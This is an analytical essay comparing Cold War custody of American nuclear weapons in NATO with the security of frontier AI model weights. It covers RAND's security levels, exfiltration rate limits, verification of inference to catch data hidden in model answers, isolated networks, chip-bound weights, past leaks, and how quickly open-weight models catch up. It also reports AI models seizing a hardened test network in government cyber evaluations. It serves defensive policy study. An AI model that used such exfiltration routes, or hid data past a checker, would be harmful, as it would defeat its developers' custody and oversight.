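Late that year, five members of the committee and Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos physicist, toured more than fifteen nuclear weapon sites in eight countries, from Britain to Turkey. At one base Agnew noticed German fighter-bombers carrying American nuclear bombs. Gizmodo, quoting the National Security Archive, reports that the German pilots had virtual control over the bombs. Agnew later recalled that the only American guard was a young soldier with a rifle. Holifield sent the group's report to President Kennedy with a covering letter that called the system of weapons custody "fictional" (Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, 1961).

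A State Department observer reached a similar conclusion after visiting NATO bases in April 1962. His survey, the National Security Archive's *Operation of NATO Stockpile Program* (1962), gives most detail on the Jupiter, a nuclear-armed missile that the United States had placed in Italy and Turkey. Three Jupiters stood upright at each launch position with their warheads attached, ready to fire within fifteen minutes. Six American air policemen served there as custodians, normally with only one on patrol. They carried pistols for self-defence, but the host country's troops controlled the gate and guarded the missiles. An American officer in the launch van wore the three keys needed to prepare the missiles for firing.

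The Americans couldn't reach the warheads unless the host country's crew lowered the missiles. Removing all the warheads in an emergency would have taken forty-five hours. The observer called American custody of them "essentially symbolic", and wrote that allied forces could easily take the weapons mounted on their aircraft and missiles. About two years earlier, the United States had assured the Soviet Union that its custody was "exclusive".

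In the mid-1950s the Joint Chiefs ruled that the United States should keep no more weapons in places it did not fully control than it could quickly remove. By 1962, officers at the American headquarters for Europe admitted that they had too few planes to evacuate the whole theatre at once, and were planning to clear one country at a time.

No ally is known to have tried to seize a weapon. This is only weak evidence that the guards were effective, since the allies had strong reasons to stay on good terms with Washington. Holifield himself told Lemnitzer that security had improved greatly since 1960.

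The weak custody was partly deliberate. Eisenhower privately favoured giving allies effective control while the United States kept nominal possession. Ramey's *The JCAE and the Civilian Control of Atomic Energy* recounts how a New York newspaper reported on a closed committee session on custody in February 1960, and how the president discussed the matter in public the same morning. Eisenhower said that the United States should not deny its allies what its enemies already had. Yet his administration resisted writing joint possession into law. In a December 1960 letter cited in the National Security Archive's summary, it told the committee that such a law would limit American freedom of action.

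Holifield preferred to change the statute. He pointed out that the Atomic Energy Act used the words "transfer" and "possession" but never "custody", and complained that most of Congress believed the law was in force while officials were evading it. His committee's report listed six possible arrangements, from complete American possession to handing weapons over to individual allies. Congress could have debated any of these openly, but a vague idea of custody let officials move along that range without a vote.

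### A lock in place of a guard

During the 1960 tour, Agnew suggested an electronic device that would keep a weapon unusable without a signal from its American holders. The government's laboratories soon built a working version. Kennedy took up the matter within weeks of receiving the committee's report. The Federation of American Scientists' *NSAM List* shows that on 6 April 1961 the White House issued one order on protecting NATO's nuclear weapons from unauthorised use and another on deploying missiles to Turkey. According to the National Security Archive, Kennedy then stopped sending more weapons to allied forces until plans for locks were under way.

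On 6 June 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks, later known as permissive action links, for all the nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, including those of American units. The White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), a memorandum attached to the order, describes the first designs. Bombs and longer-range missiles would get an electromechanical lock that left the weapon inoperable until someone entered a preset number. Some older bombs would get a combination lock over the socket for the arming plug, which the bomb needed to work. For these bombs and for short-range weapons, custodians would keep the plugs in safes that could destroy their contents.

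Anyone who overpowers or persuades a weapon's guard can use the weapon, unless it has a lock that stops it from working without a code. The code can be held at a headquarters hundreds of miles away, so an ally can store the weapon, mount it on an aircraft and practise with it without being able to set it off. If the United States gave the code to the custodian at the base, anyone who overpowered or persuaded the custodian could again use the weapon.

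Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, wrote the memorandum and considered four purposes for a lock: stopping a deranged individual, meeting the legal and political requirement of American control, preventing unauthorised use by American or allied troops in a crisis, and keeping the weapon useless to a group or foreign power that had seized it. He thought the available equipment would give probably decisive protection against a deranged individual and would deter unauthorised use by troops. He left the legal question to others. He did not think the locks could fully prevent a captor from using the weapon unless it destroyed itself when someone tried to bypass them. An early lock mainly provided time to recover or destroy the weapon.

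Locks could make the weapons less ready for use. Lemnitzer warned the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy that the United States could in effect disarm itself if war destroyed a headquarters or cut communications before the combinations arrived. The danger was real, since the committee had found one base relying on commercial telephone lines to reach the American commander in Paris. The committee had wanted locks only on weapons that foreigners might reach, and it objected to putting them on weapons held solely by Americans. But an American colonel could also act without orders, and a guard under that colonel's command would offer little protection against this.

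The AEC asked for $23.3 million for the full programme, a small sum by military standards, and Wiesner's memorandum gave August 1964 as the expected completion date for installation. A smaller programme, covering only the Jupiters and the bombs on allied alert aircraft, could have finished in June 1963. The National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave the work top priority that March, but fitting locks to all the shorter-range weapons still took until the mid-1970s. Later versions allow only a few attempts at the code and can disable the weapon. Little public information exists on how they work, as a Columbia University page on the subject notes, so outsiders have to take much of their reputation on trust.

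When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, Ukraine had thousands of nuclear warheads on its territory, but Moscow held the codes and ran the command system. Ukraine agreed in 1994 to give the warheads up. The locks were probably not decisive, because analysts still dispute whether Ukraine's engineers could have got round them in time, and the country also faced heavy diplomatic pressure.

Giving an ally hosted access to an AI model is like giving it a locked bomb, because the ally can train its staff on the model and build systems around it without being able to keep it. The holder could hand over the weights on similar terms only if the hardware that runs them had a lock.

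### Keys, ships and consultations

Britain had obtained a different kind of control before the locks arrived. Under an agreement of February 1958, the United States supplied sixty Thor missiles, which Royal Air Force crews operated in eastern England until 1963. For each missile, a British officer's key began the launch sequence and an American officer's key armed the warhead. If both officers obeyed their orders, neither government could fire the missile alone. The United States gave up sole control over firing the Thors and received a base within range of Moscow. The arrangement was weaker than a coded lock, because British troops on a British base could have taken the American's key.

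American bombers needed separate rules because no British officer held a key to them. On 7 June 1958 two senior diplomats, Murphy and Dean (1958), signed procedures to follow before nuclear forces based in Britain went into action. The procedures distinguished early intelligence that an enemy intended to attack from a short warning by radar. The British prime minister would have had a chance to take part in the decision, though perhaps for only a few minutes if the warning came from radar.

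When American cruise missiles arrived in the early 1980s, Britain could again have had a second key, but it would have had to buy the missiles. It declined and relied on the older understanding about joint decisions.

In the early 1960s, the United States proposed the Multilateral Force, a fleet of about twenty-five surface ships carrying Polaris missiles. NATO members would have owned the ships jointly, and each ship would have had sailors from several member countries so that no one country could take the missiles. The United States would have kept a veto over firing them. The plan was meant mostly to give West Germany a visible part in a nuclear force without a bomb of its own.

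Few governments liked the proposed Multilateral Force, a NATO fleet armed with nuclear missiles. France refused to take part, British leaders were lukewarm, and the Soviet Union objected to any German share in nuclear weapons. European sceptics wondered why they should pay for ships that could not fire without American approval. President Johnson stopped pressing for the plan in December 1964. Two years earlier, at Nassau, Kennedy had agreed to sell Polaris missiles to Britain, which would fit them with its own warheads and carry them in its own submarines. Britain promised the submarines to NATO except when its "supreme national interests" were at stake. It could decide on its own to fire the missiles, but it came to depend on the United States to supply them.

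After the Multilateral Force failed, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara turned to consultation. In December 1966 NATO created the Nuclear Planning Group, where allied defence ministers discuss nuclear policy, plans and the circumstances in which the alliance might use nuclear weapons. The United States had to disclose more about its arsenal and war plans. The ministers gained influence over policy in peacetime but no power to release a weapon or block its use. NATO members had already agreed in 1962 to consult before nuclear use if time and circumstances allowed, which left the decision to whoever judged whether there was time to consult.

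Some allies also had private understandings with Washington. According to the National Security Archive, the United States wanted these to be loose, to protect its "freedom of action", and secret, so that other European members would not ask for the same. Britain had the best terms. Canada had similar arrangements, and West Germany had a less comprehensive one from the late 1960s. In 1965 Britain and the United States agreed to consult over nuclear depth charges stored in Britain for a Dutch unit, but concealed their basic understanding from the Dutch.

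### Does sharing break the Non-Proliferation Treaty?

Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty bars nuclear-weapon states from transferring nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, directly or indirectly. Article II bars the other parties from receiving them. Nuclear sharing appears to conflict with both articles, since allied pilots train to carry American bombs into battle.

In 1967, while still negotiating the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States told its allies that the treaty covered nuclear weapons and control over them, but not delivery vehicles such as aircraft. Under this reading, stationing American bombs on allied soil did not count as a transfer as long as Americans kept control of them. The United States would release the bombs only after a decision to go to war, "at which time the treaty would no longer be controlling". American officials showed this reading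 to Soviet negotiators, who did not challenge it. By then the treaty ruled out anything like a jointly owned fleet that could fire without American consent, which had been the Soviet Union's main worry.

Many non-aligned states reject the American reading. They argue that the treaty's text contains no exception for war, and that the American reading would lift the ban on transfer just when it matters most. They also object that training non-nuclear states in peacetime prepares them for a transfer the treaty forbids. The United States published its reading in July 1968, after dozens of countries had signed, and critics deny that a private understanding among a few governments can bind the rest.

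NATO replies that its arrangements were in place before the treaty took effect, that the main negotiators knew about them, and that the United States keeps absolute control of the bombs in peacetime. NATO has the stronger case on peacetime custody, at least since the locks were installed. The observer who toured the bases in 1962 would have found that case harder to make. NATO's wartime case is weaker because it relies on an exception that the negotiators chose not to write down. Russia, which had criticised nuclear sharing for years, cited the American example when it announced in 2023 that it would station nuclear weapons in Belarus.

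In 2025, the United States still had an estimated 125 to 130 nuclear bombs in Europe. Belgium, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands assign aircraft to deliver them, but the United States holds the codes needed to arm them.

### Presence, control, consultation and veto

Allies who asked for a share in nuclear weapons might want weapons on their soil, the technical ability to fire them, a voice in planning, or the power to stop someone else from firing them. The United States could grant one of these and withhold the others.

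| Arrangement | Where the weapons were | Could the ally fire without Washington? | The ally's say in their use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bombs on allied aircraft, and Jupiter missiles, before locks | The host's bases | Probably, by taking them | Its crews could refuse to fly or launch |
| Bombs on allied aircraft after locks | The host's bases | Not without the code or time to defeat the lock | Its crews could refuse to fly; a voice in planning from 1966 |
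| Thor missiles | British bases | Only by taking the American key | A veto through the British key |
| Multilateral Force (abandoned) | Jointly owned ships | No | A share in the decision, with an American veto |
| Polaris missiles sold to Britain | British submarines | Yes, with British warheads | The full decision |

Even if a host refused to fly, American crews could still use their own nuclear weapons from its territory or on it, so the refusal didn't give the host a veto over all American nuclear weapons. Italy had noticed this gap. According to the National Security Archive, the Italian government wanted "control in the use" of any nuclear weapon on its soil. West Germany had even more reason to worry, because many of the shorter-range weapons would have exploded there.

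Defenders of sharing credit it with keeping West Germany and Italy from building bombs. There is some support for this, as both had explored a joint programme with France and neither went on to build a weapon. But West Germany had also promised in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons on its territory, and it depended on American troops for its defence. The record isn't enough to separate the effect of sharing from these other causes. France accepted American warheads for its forces in Germany while it was building its own bomb, so sharing supplemented its national programme rather than replacing it. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy held a hearing on the necessary agreement in September 1961 (*Agreement for Cooperation for Mutual Defense Purposes with the Republic of France*, 1961).

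The United States could also limit what an ally did by refusing to sell it missiles. Lemnitzer told the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy that the United States had a complete veto over such purchases for the time being. He expected the veto to weaken as Britain and France became able to supply other countries, though he did not yet think the problem was acute.

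## Security assessments: whether model weights can be held

An American officer at a NATO base could at least count the bombs to check that none were missing. Copying a weights file leaves the original in place, so a count cannot detect it, and an AI developer has to prevent the copying or interrupt it.

### RAND's five security levels

Most people who work on this problem use a scale that the American research organisation RAND set out in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six government security specialists. It listed 38 ways an attacker might reach a model's weights and looked for real cases of each. The experts then estimated how feasible each method was for five classes of attacker, from amateurs to the best-resourced states, against a technology company with ordinary security. RAND used these estimates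 to work out which defences a holder would need against each class.

| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Some of the defences it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Basic encryption and a log of who opens sensitive files |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights on servers only, with monitoring of every copy |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Access only through software that makes copying hard |
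| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies | Hardware limits on outgoing data; confidential computing |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network; protection equivalent to that for top-secret material |

RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from the national security agencies. RAND also defines SL5 more loosely than the four lower levels. A system at those levels "can likely thwart" its attackers, while the holder of an SL5 system need only be able to claim plausibly that it can.

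The levels rest on expert judgement, since nobody has measured how often such defences fail. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed widely about the top two levels. Some thought SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. The feasibility estimates also refer to a single operation, but a state can try repeatedly. If each attempt had a one-in-twenty chance of success and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in twenty attempts would be about 64 percent.

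### Where developers stand

Developers rarely say which level they have reached, which is reasonable because the answer would help attackers. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, Lisa Thiergart, the first author of a draft standard for SL5, estimated that most laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving on to SL3. She stressed that none of this was public. She also said that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own laptops, which RAND's SL2 rules out. This is one person's estimate, though she works closely with the laboratories' security staff.

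In May 2025 Anthropic described its ASL-3 protections against weight theft by non-state attackers. They include limits on how fast data can leave its systems and a requirement that two people authorise certain actions. That same month Anthropic narrowed the standard to exclude sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a state. RAND's similarly named SL3 is meant to stop insiders, so ASL-3 covers somewhat less of the insider threat.

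An outside critic doubts that Anthropic keeps even the narrower promise. The post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* notes that Anthropic promised to withstand corporate espionage teams, which the post takes to include teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Those companies also supply Anthropic with computing capacity, which puts some of their employees close to its models. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute from public evidence.

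Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risk, recommends security roughly at SL4 for models that could stand in for the few experts able to design new biological or chemical weapons, or that could automate AI research. Anthropic makes this recommendation to the whole industry and declines to commit to it alone. In its earlier policy, it had promised to pause if it could not put the required protections in place. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, explains the company's reasoning that some commitments make sense only if competitors match them, because a company that kept them alone might fall behind.

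That argument counts against leaving custody to private holders without a licence. A holder has said roughly how much security a dangerous model would need, and that competition prevents it from promising that much. Legally requiring that security of every domestic developer would remove part of the competitive pressure, though foreign competitors would remain.

In its Frontier Safety Roadmap of 19 October 2026, Anthropic aims to complete most of a list of security improvements by July 2027. It also thinks its systems could plausibly automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. The company expects to have met most of its goals by then, but the deadline for the security improvements is some months later.

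### Fewer copies and fewer people

The simplest defence is to keep few copies of the weights and give few people access to them. RAND's second level already requires a company to gather its copies onto a limited number of monitored systems. Commercial service makes it harder to limit copies. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting weights in use, explains that a provider has to run its models across rented chips, shared data centres and distant locations to meet demand. A company that served a model from one building would have less to guard, but it could handle fewer customers and would have no backup if the building lost power.

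RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access to model weights. Some insisted that the weights cannot be secure unless that number falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impossible. RAND suggests easing the conflict with software that lets researchers run and study a model but not copy its weights.

In October 2024, Anthropic published plans to grant access to weights only temporarily, with a stated reason and a colleague's approval. It also planned to plant fake weights as bait to detect anyone who accessed them. The main drawback of such rules is that they slow research. A researcher who wants to examine a model's internal workings has to wait for approval and may find that the permitted software cannot run the experiment.

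Requiring a second person's approval makes it harder for one bribed or disgruntled employee to take the weights, but does little if the company's leaders want to misuse the model. To address this problem, Anthropic's policy recommends that, for models able to automate research, internal controls should bind everyone up to the chief executive. It doesn't specify who would enforce those controls against the chief executive.

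### How long copying takes

Weights files are large, so a holder can slow a thief down by limiting how fast data leaves the building. The time needed to copy a file is its size divided by the speed of the connection. Suppose that a model has a trillion parameters and each takes up one byte. The file is then one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits:

- at 10 gigabits per second, copying takes 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes;
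- at 10 megabits per second, it takes 800,000 seconds, or about nine days.

A security team that reviews its logs once a day would probably find the fast copy only after it was complete, but would have several chances to catch the slow one. A limit built into the hardware holds even when an intruder controls the software. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a paper on compressing text, states the underlying rule that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes.

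The copy could take less than nine days, however, because weights can be compressed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites preliminary work suggesting that about one bit per parameter is probably achievable. At that level, the example file would shrink to an eighth of its size, and the slow copy would take about 28 hours. A holder should therefore base the limit on the compressed size. Each additional site that serves the model also needs its own limit.

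Strict limits on outgoing data also hurt paying customers. A 10-megabit-per-second connection can send about 108 gigabytes a day, but *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) reports that data centres serving models often exchange hundreds of gigabytes a day with their users. RAND's experts argued heatedly about this defence. Some considered it extremely useful and nearly painless, while others thought it both ineffective and ruinous for legitimate use.

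Much of the disagreement may depend on what the model produces. Ordinary text compresses far better than weights do, so a provider that compresses its answers can set a tighter data limit without cutting off users. *Haiku to Opus* goes further, proposing that the most capable model answer only a weaker model's questions, within a small data allowance. The weaker model would then write the full reply. That might suit a user with a hard technical question, but the user would no longer be talking to the best model.

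Rinberg and colleagues propose a defence against a compromised server that hides stolen data in a model's ordinary answers. A model generates its answers using random numbers, so a second, trusted computer with the same numbers can rerun the model and check whether the answers nearly match. Small differences between chips are normal, but larger ones are a warning sign. In tests on a model with 30 billion parameters, the method cut the data that could escape unnoticed to less than 0.5 percent of the traffic. They estimate that secretly copying a one-terabyte model from a service with 1,000 gigabytes of daily traffic would then take more than 200 days instead of about one.

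The result is encouraging, but the models tested were much smaller than frontier models. The method covers only theft through a model's answers, and it requires the checking computer to be secure. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that it had built a prototype of this kind of check for its production service. Related work to sign its internal traffic had so far caught one rare, harmless fault.

The benefit of slowing a leak depends on how fast the holder reacts and how long the model stays valuable. If the leak takes days or weeks, the security team has time to step in, and if it takes years, the model may have little value by the time the leak is complete.

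Slowing a thief down helps only if someone notices, and developers do not always notice quickly. In April 2026 an outside tip alerted Anthropic that a few contractors had gained unauthorised use of its models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, they had access for several weeks, including about two weeks with Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it, and nobody took any weights. The company presumably watches its weights more closely than its contractors' accounts, but several weeks is longer than the slow copy in the example would take.

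### Isolated networks

A holder can also disconnect the weights from the outside world. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) set out how a laboratory might do this in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. Their March draft comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that wants laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Thiergart and colleagues assume an attacker comparable to a thousand experts with years to work, up to $1 billion, and skills well ahead of anything public.

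Under the draft, the laboratory's whole development network has no outside connection. The weights are kept within it in "weight enclaves", each in a single building. Machines in the enclaves run only approved and signed software. Hardware limits how much data can leave an enclave, and larger transfers must go on encrypted disks. Staff need the highest of five grades of vetting to enter the secure area unescorted, and they must still work in pairs. They cannot bring in wireless devices.

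Developers now spread some training runs across several sites that exchange large amounts of data, and Thiergart and colleagues concede that their limits might make this infeasible. As a workaround, they suggest carrying training updates between sites on disks once a day, though they call the idea speculative.

The draft also makes no provision for serving models to the public, since outsiders cannot reach any part of its network. It is mainly for a laboratory whose models do its own research, at a stage when the draft predicts that internal use will earn more than customers do. Such a laboratory would have excellent protection against theft, but no customers or outside researchers would be using the model, so none of them could notice a problem with it.

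There is little experience with isolated networks so far. Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that, after early discussions, it was sceptical of isolated networks within the next one to two years. By October it had built prototype environments and run work in them to measure the lost productivity, but it had not published a figure. It had not focused on physical security to match, but it planned to run some models for use in isolated environments soon.

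RAND is now more optimistic than in its 2024 judgement, but only about a limited set of uses. Its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) presents a design for SL5 buildings that would run finished models, using devices that let data pass in only one direction. RAND believes that developers could build them with proven technology, and recommends that they begin detailed design and prototypes. The buildings would have limited connections, fixed software and few people with physical access. These restrictions would rule out running a mass-market chatbot, and RAND recommends the buildings for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

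### Weights that run only on approved chips

Encryption protects a stored file, but a chip has to decrypt the weights to use them. Confidential computing reduces this exposure by decrypting data only inside a protected part of the hardware, which the server's owner and other software on the server can't access. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed in 2024 that this was an important next step, though it was not yet ready for production.

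The SL5 draft extends the idea to weights that only approved chips can use. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret key, which the chip uses to prove which chip it is and that it is running approved software before it receives the weights. The weights arrive encrypted, and the chip blocks the rest of the server from its memory before decrypting them. Data passing between chips also stays encrypted. Someone who copied the file could not use it without an approved chip or the key.

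This is the closest equivalent in AI to the permissive action link, the coded lock on American nuclear bombs in Europe. It would serve the same purpose, letting a holder place weights in someone else's data centre, even abroad, and still decide when they run. Like the first of those locks, however, it may not stop a capable state that has the hardware and plenty of time.

Current chips do not meet the draft's requirements. Nvidia's Blackwell processors, for example, depend on a secure area in the server's central processor to isolate their memory and check their code. Commercial makers also exclude physical attacks from the threats they promise to resist. Chip designers need years to add such features, so a laboratory that wants them in 2029 has to persuade its suppliers now. The requirements would also slow researchers, because every change to the software that handles the weights would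 need testing and a signature before it could run.

### Leaks and thefts on record

The best-known loss of a leading model's weights happened without a break-in. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its language model LLaMA to researchers who applied for them. About a week later someone posted the files online, and Meta could not recall the copies. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cites LLaMA and a model from the French company Mistral. Mistral's chief executive confirmed the leak of its model in January 2024 and blamed an employee of a customer with early access.

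In both cases the developer had sent the weights to people outside the company, who were supposed to keep them private. Better security at Meta's own data centres would not have helped. A government that shares weights with an ally takes a similar risk, however well it guards its own copy.

No leading developer has publicly confirmed the theft of a closed frontier model's weights since then. That is fairly good evidence that no such model has leaked to the public, because people would have found and run it. It is much weaker evidence against quiet copying by a state, which would have good reason to keep the weights to itself. Many of the national security experts who spoke to RAND said the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A rival model that behaves like the original would not prove theft, since its developer might have trained it on the original's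 answers.

Companies can also keep security breaches from the public. The *New York Times* reported in July 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details of its technology from employees' discussions. OpenAI had told its staff but not the public. The hacker did not reach the systems where the company builds and keeps its models.

Guarding the weights would not have protected those discussions. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a 2026 companion to its work on weights, points out that know-how is spread across code, documents, experiments and people's heads. An employee can reveal some of it in a short conversation.

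A duty to report would make the public record more informative. In its June 2026 legislative proposals, Anthropic (2026) includes the theft of a covered model's weights in its definition of a "critical safety incident". A law could require developers to report every such incident to the government, in confidence if necessary. Thefts that developers had not noticed would still go unreported.

### Who would set and check the standard

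Without a licence, those who hold the weights mostly decide how much security is enough. RAND offers its security levels as guidance and says they are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. The SL5 Task Force wrote its draft with people from the laboratories and thanks senior security officers at Anthropic and OpenAI, though not all of those it thanks necessarily endorse the contents. The American government would have its own official approve a building for classified work, but the draft gives that job to the company's chief security officer or site manager. Anthropic grades its own progress and removes sensitive details from the public version of its roadmap.

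RAND has also studied how governments enforce security in the nuclear, chemical and health-care industries. It found that capable institutions, clear requirements, and ways to verify and enforce compliance are all essential. Private groups can write requirements, and outside auditors, like those promised in September's Joint Commitment, can do some of the verification. Enforcement is harder to supply voluntarily. A government could refuse to buy from a developer with poor security, but this would not matter to a company that sold mainly to the public or kept its best model for its own research.

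Companies may be unable to reach the top level, SL5, without government help. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether private vetting of employees can ever be good enough, and think companies may need classified contracts or new legal powers. In an essay for IFP, an American think tank, researchers behind RAND's 2024 report propose a national "sprint" to reach SL5. A government could provide this help without requiring AI companies to be licensed.

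Anthropic itself argues that third parties should eventually decide which developers must make a case for their safety, and whether the case is adequate. Congress could partly achieve this with a law that set security standards and provided for inspections and fines, without requiring developers to get permission in advance. Under such a law, inspectors might find a weakness only after the weights had been stolen, and a fine would not recover them. Under the licensing scheme in *Certified Safe*, the regulator must verify the agreed security before training starts, so no weights exist to be stolen until the site has passed. The regulator would then know the defences of every frontier laboratory in the country, which would make its own files a target for theft. *Certified Safe* recommends that the regulator secure its information and vet its staff before the scheme begins.

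## Measurements: how long exclusive capability lasts

Even if nobody ever copies a holder's weights, other developers can train a model that does the same things. The holder's control over the capability ends when they succeed.

The first to match a leading company's new model is usually another leading company. On 5 February 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex. Google DeepMind followed two weeks later with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gives the three models between 155.3 and 156.6 points on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks (standardised tests) into one score. Each score is uncertain by several points, so the index cannot be used to rank the three. If Anthropic had withheld Opus 4.6, the public could have bought a model about as capable from OpenAI that same day. A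 domestic licensing requirement would have covered all three companies.

Most researchers measure a later event, the publication of weights for an equally capable model. After that, even people whom no company would accept as customers can use the capability. The open-weight lag is the delay between the first closed model at a given capability level and the first open-weight model to match it.

### How far behind open-weight models are

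In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had lagged the closed frontier by an average of four months since January. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, its researchers took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. They resampled the benchmark results many times to estimate how much scores vary by chance, and counted the open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of the resamples.

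That rule favors open models, and noisier scores make the lag look shorter under it. When Epoch AI required the open model's own score to be higher, the lag grew to six months. Its earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months, so the gap had widened slightly.

The gap may be even longer than six months. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them harder to the public ones. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares the two kinds of benchmark and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Some private testers may have run the open models through outside companies that served degraded versions, which would exaggerate the difference between public and private results.

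Epoch AI can also score only models that the public can test. It measures the lag from the date a company releases a closed model, but the company may have been using that model internally for months. For a government worried about what a laboratory does in-house, the lead is the lag plus the time the company had the model before releasing it.

A dangerous capability may also spread at a different speed from general ability. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, measured the lag for hacking alone in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). It estimates that leading open-weight models trail the frontier by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025.

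The two ends of that range come from different tests. The first has 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program. The easiest suit a technical person with little security experience, and the hardest normally require someone with ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was then four months old. The second test is a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months old.

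AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has few such networks. The networks also had no defenders watching for intruders. The testers did not try to get the best performance from the open models, so the true lag may be a little shorter. These results can't be applied to biology.

The American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reached similar results for GLM-5.2. It found that the model was similar to Opus 4.6 at hacking and similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was about six months old. The agencies' estimates for DeepSeek's V4 Pro differ more. It was five months behind on AISI's short tasks, while National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that CAISI put it about eight months behind in May.

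The choice of test matters even more in judging the danger of Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026. National Law Review reports that it topped a major coding leaderboard, ahead of the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI. But when AISI and CAISI tested it together, it trailed the leading US models by a wide margin on offensive hacking, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

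Later estimates are similar. In October 2026 Epoch AI published an index that covers only hacking. On that index, Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, level with the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a different general index and a simpler rule, counting back from the day a model's weights became public to the release of the first public closed model that scored at least as high. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 175 days behind on 1 December.

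The figure also depends on the day it is measured. By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, only because 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model appearing. The lag grows by a day each day and drops when someone publishes new weights, so a figure taken on a release day will always look short.

A lag in months also doesn't measure how much the newest models can do that older ones cannot. In June 2026, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a general index, matching a closed model 3.4 months older, but the best closed model had already reached 60 (yaroslavvb, 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?*).

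Sometimes that difference decides whether an attack works at all. AISI built a hardened network with modern protections and no planted route in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol, only a few months older than GPT-6 Astra, failed every time. The test was easier than a real attack because nobody was responding to the intrusion, one important Windows protection was off, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

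Together, these measurements suggest that a capability in a publicly released model reaches open weights in roughly two to eight months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year or less. Regulators have no data centre to inspect when a model runs on such a card.

### The falling cost of reproduction

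The compute needed to train a model to a given level of capability falls every year as researchers improve training methods, model designs and data, so the cost of chips may not keep out rivals that train their own models. Estimates of how fast this algorithmic efficiency improves differ widely.

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) compared how well models from 2012 to 2023 predicted text. The compute needed to reach a given score halved about every eight months, or fell nearly threefold a year. In December 2025 Epoch AI put the rate at about sixfold a year, with a very wide range. That same month a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, estimated that the compute needed to match a capability somebody has already demonstrated falls 16- to 60-fold a year. A follower can be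 expected to move faster because it knows the goal is reachable and may be able to learn from the first model's answers.

If the compute needed falls by a factor *r* each year, the time for it to fall from *A* to *B* is

years = log(*A* / *B*) / log(*r*)

If a capability first required 5 × 10^26 FLOP and the compute required falls by a factor of three each year, a rival limited to 10^25 FLOP, one fiftieth of the original requirement, has to wait log 50 / log 3, or about 3.6 years. The table also shows the time until the capability needs only 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in *Certified Safe* and the FRONTIER Act.

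| Yearly fall in compute needed | Years until 10^26 FLOP is enough | Years until 10^25 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.5 | 3.6 |
| 6-fold | 0.9 | 2.2 |
| 16-fold | 0.6 | 1.4 |
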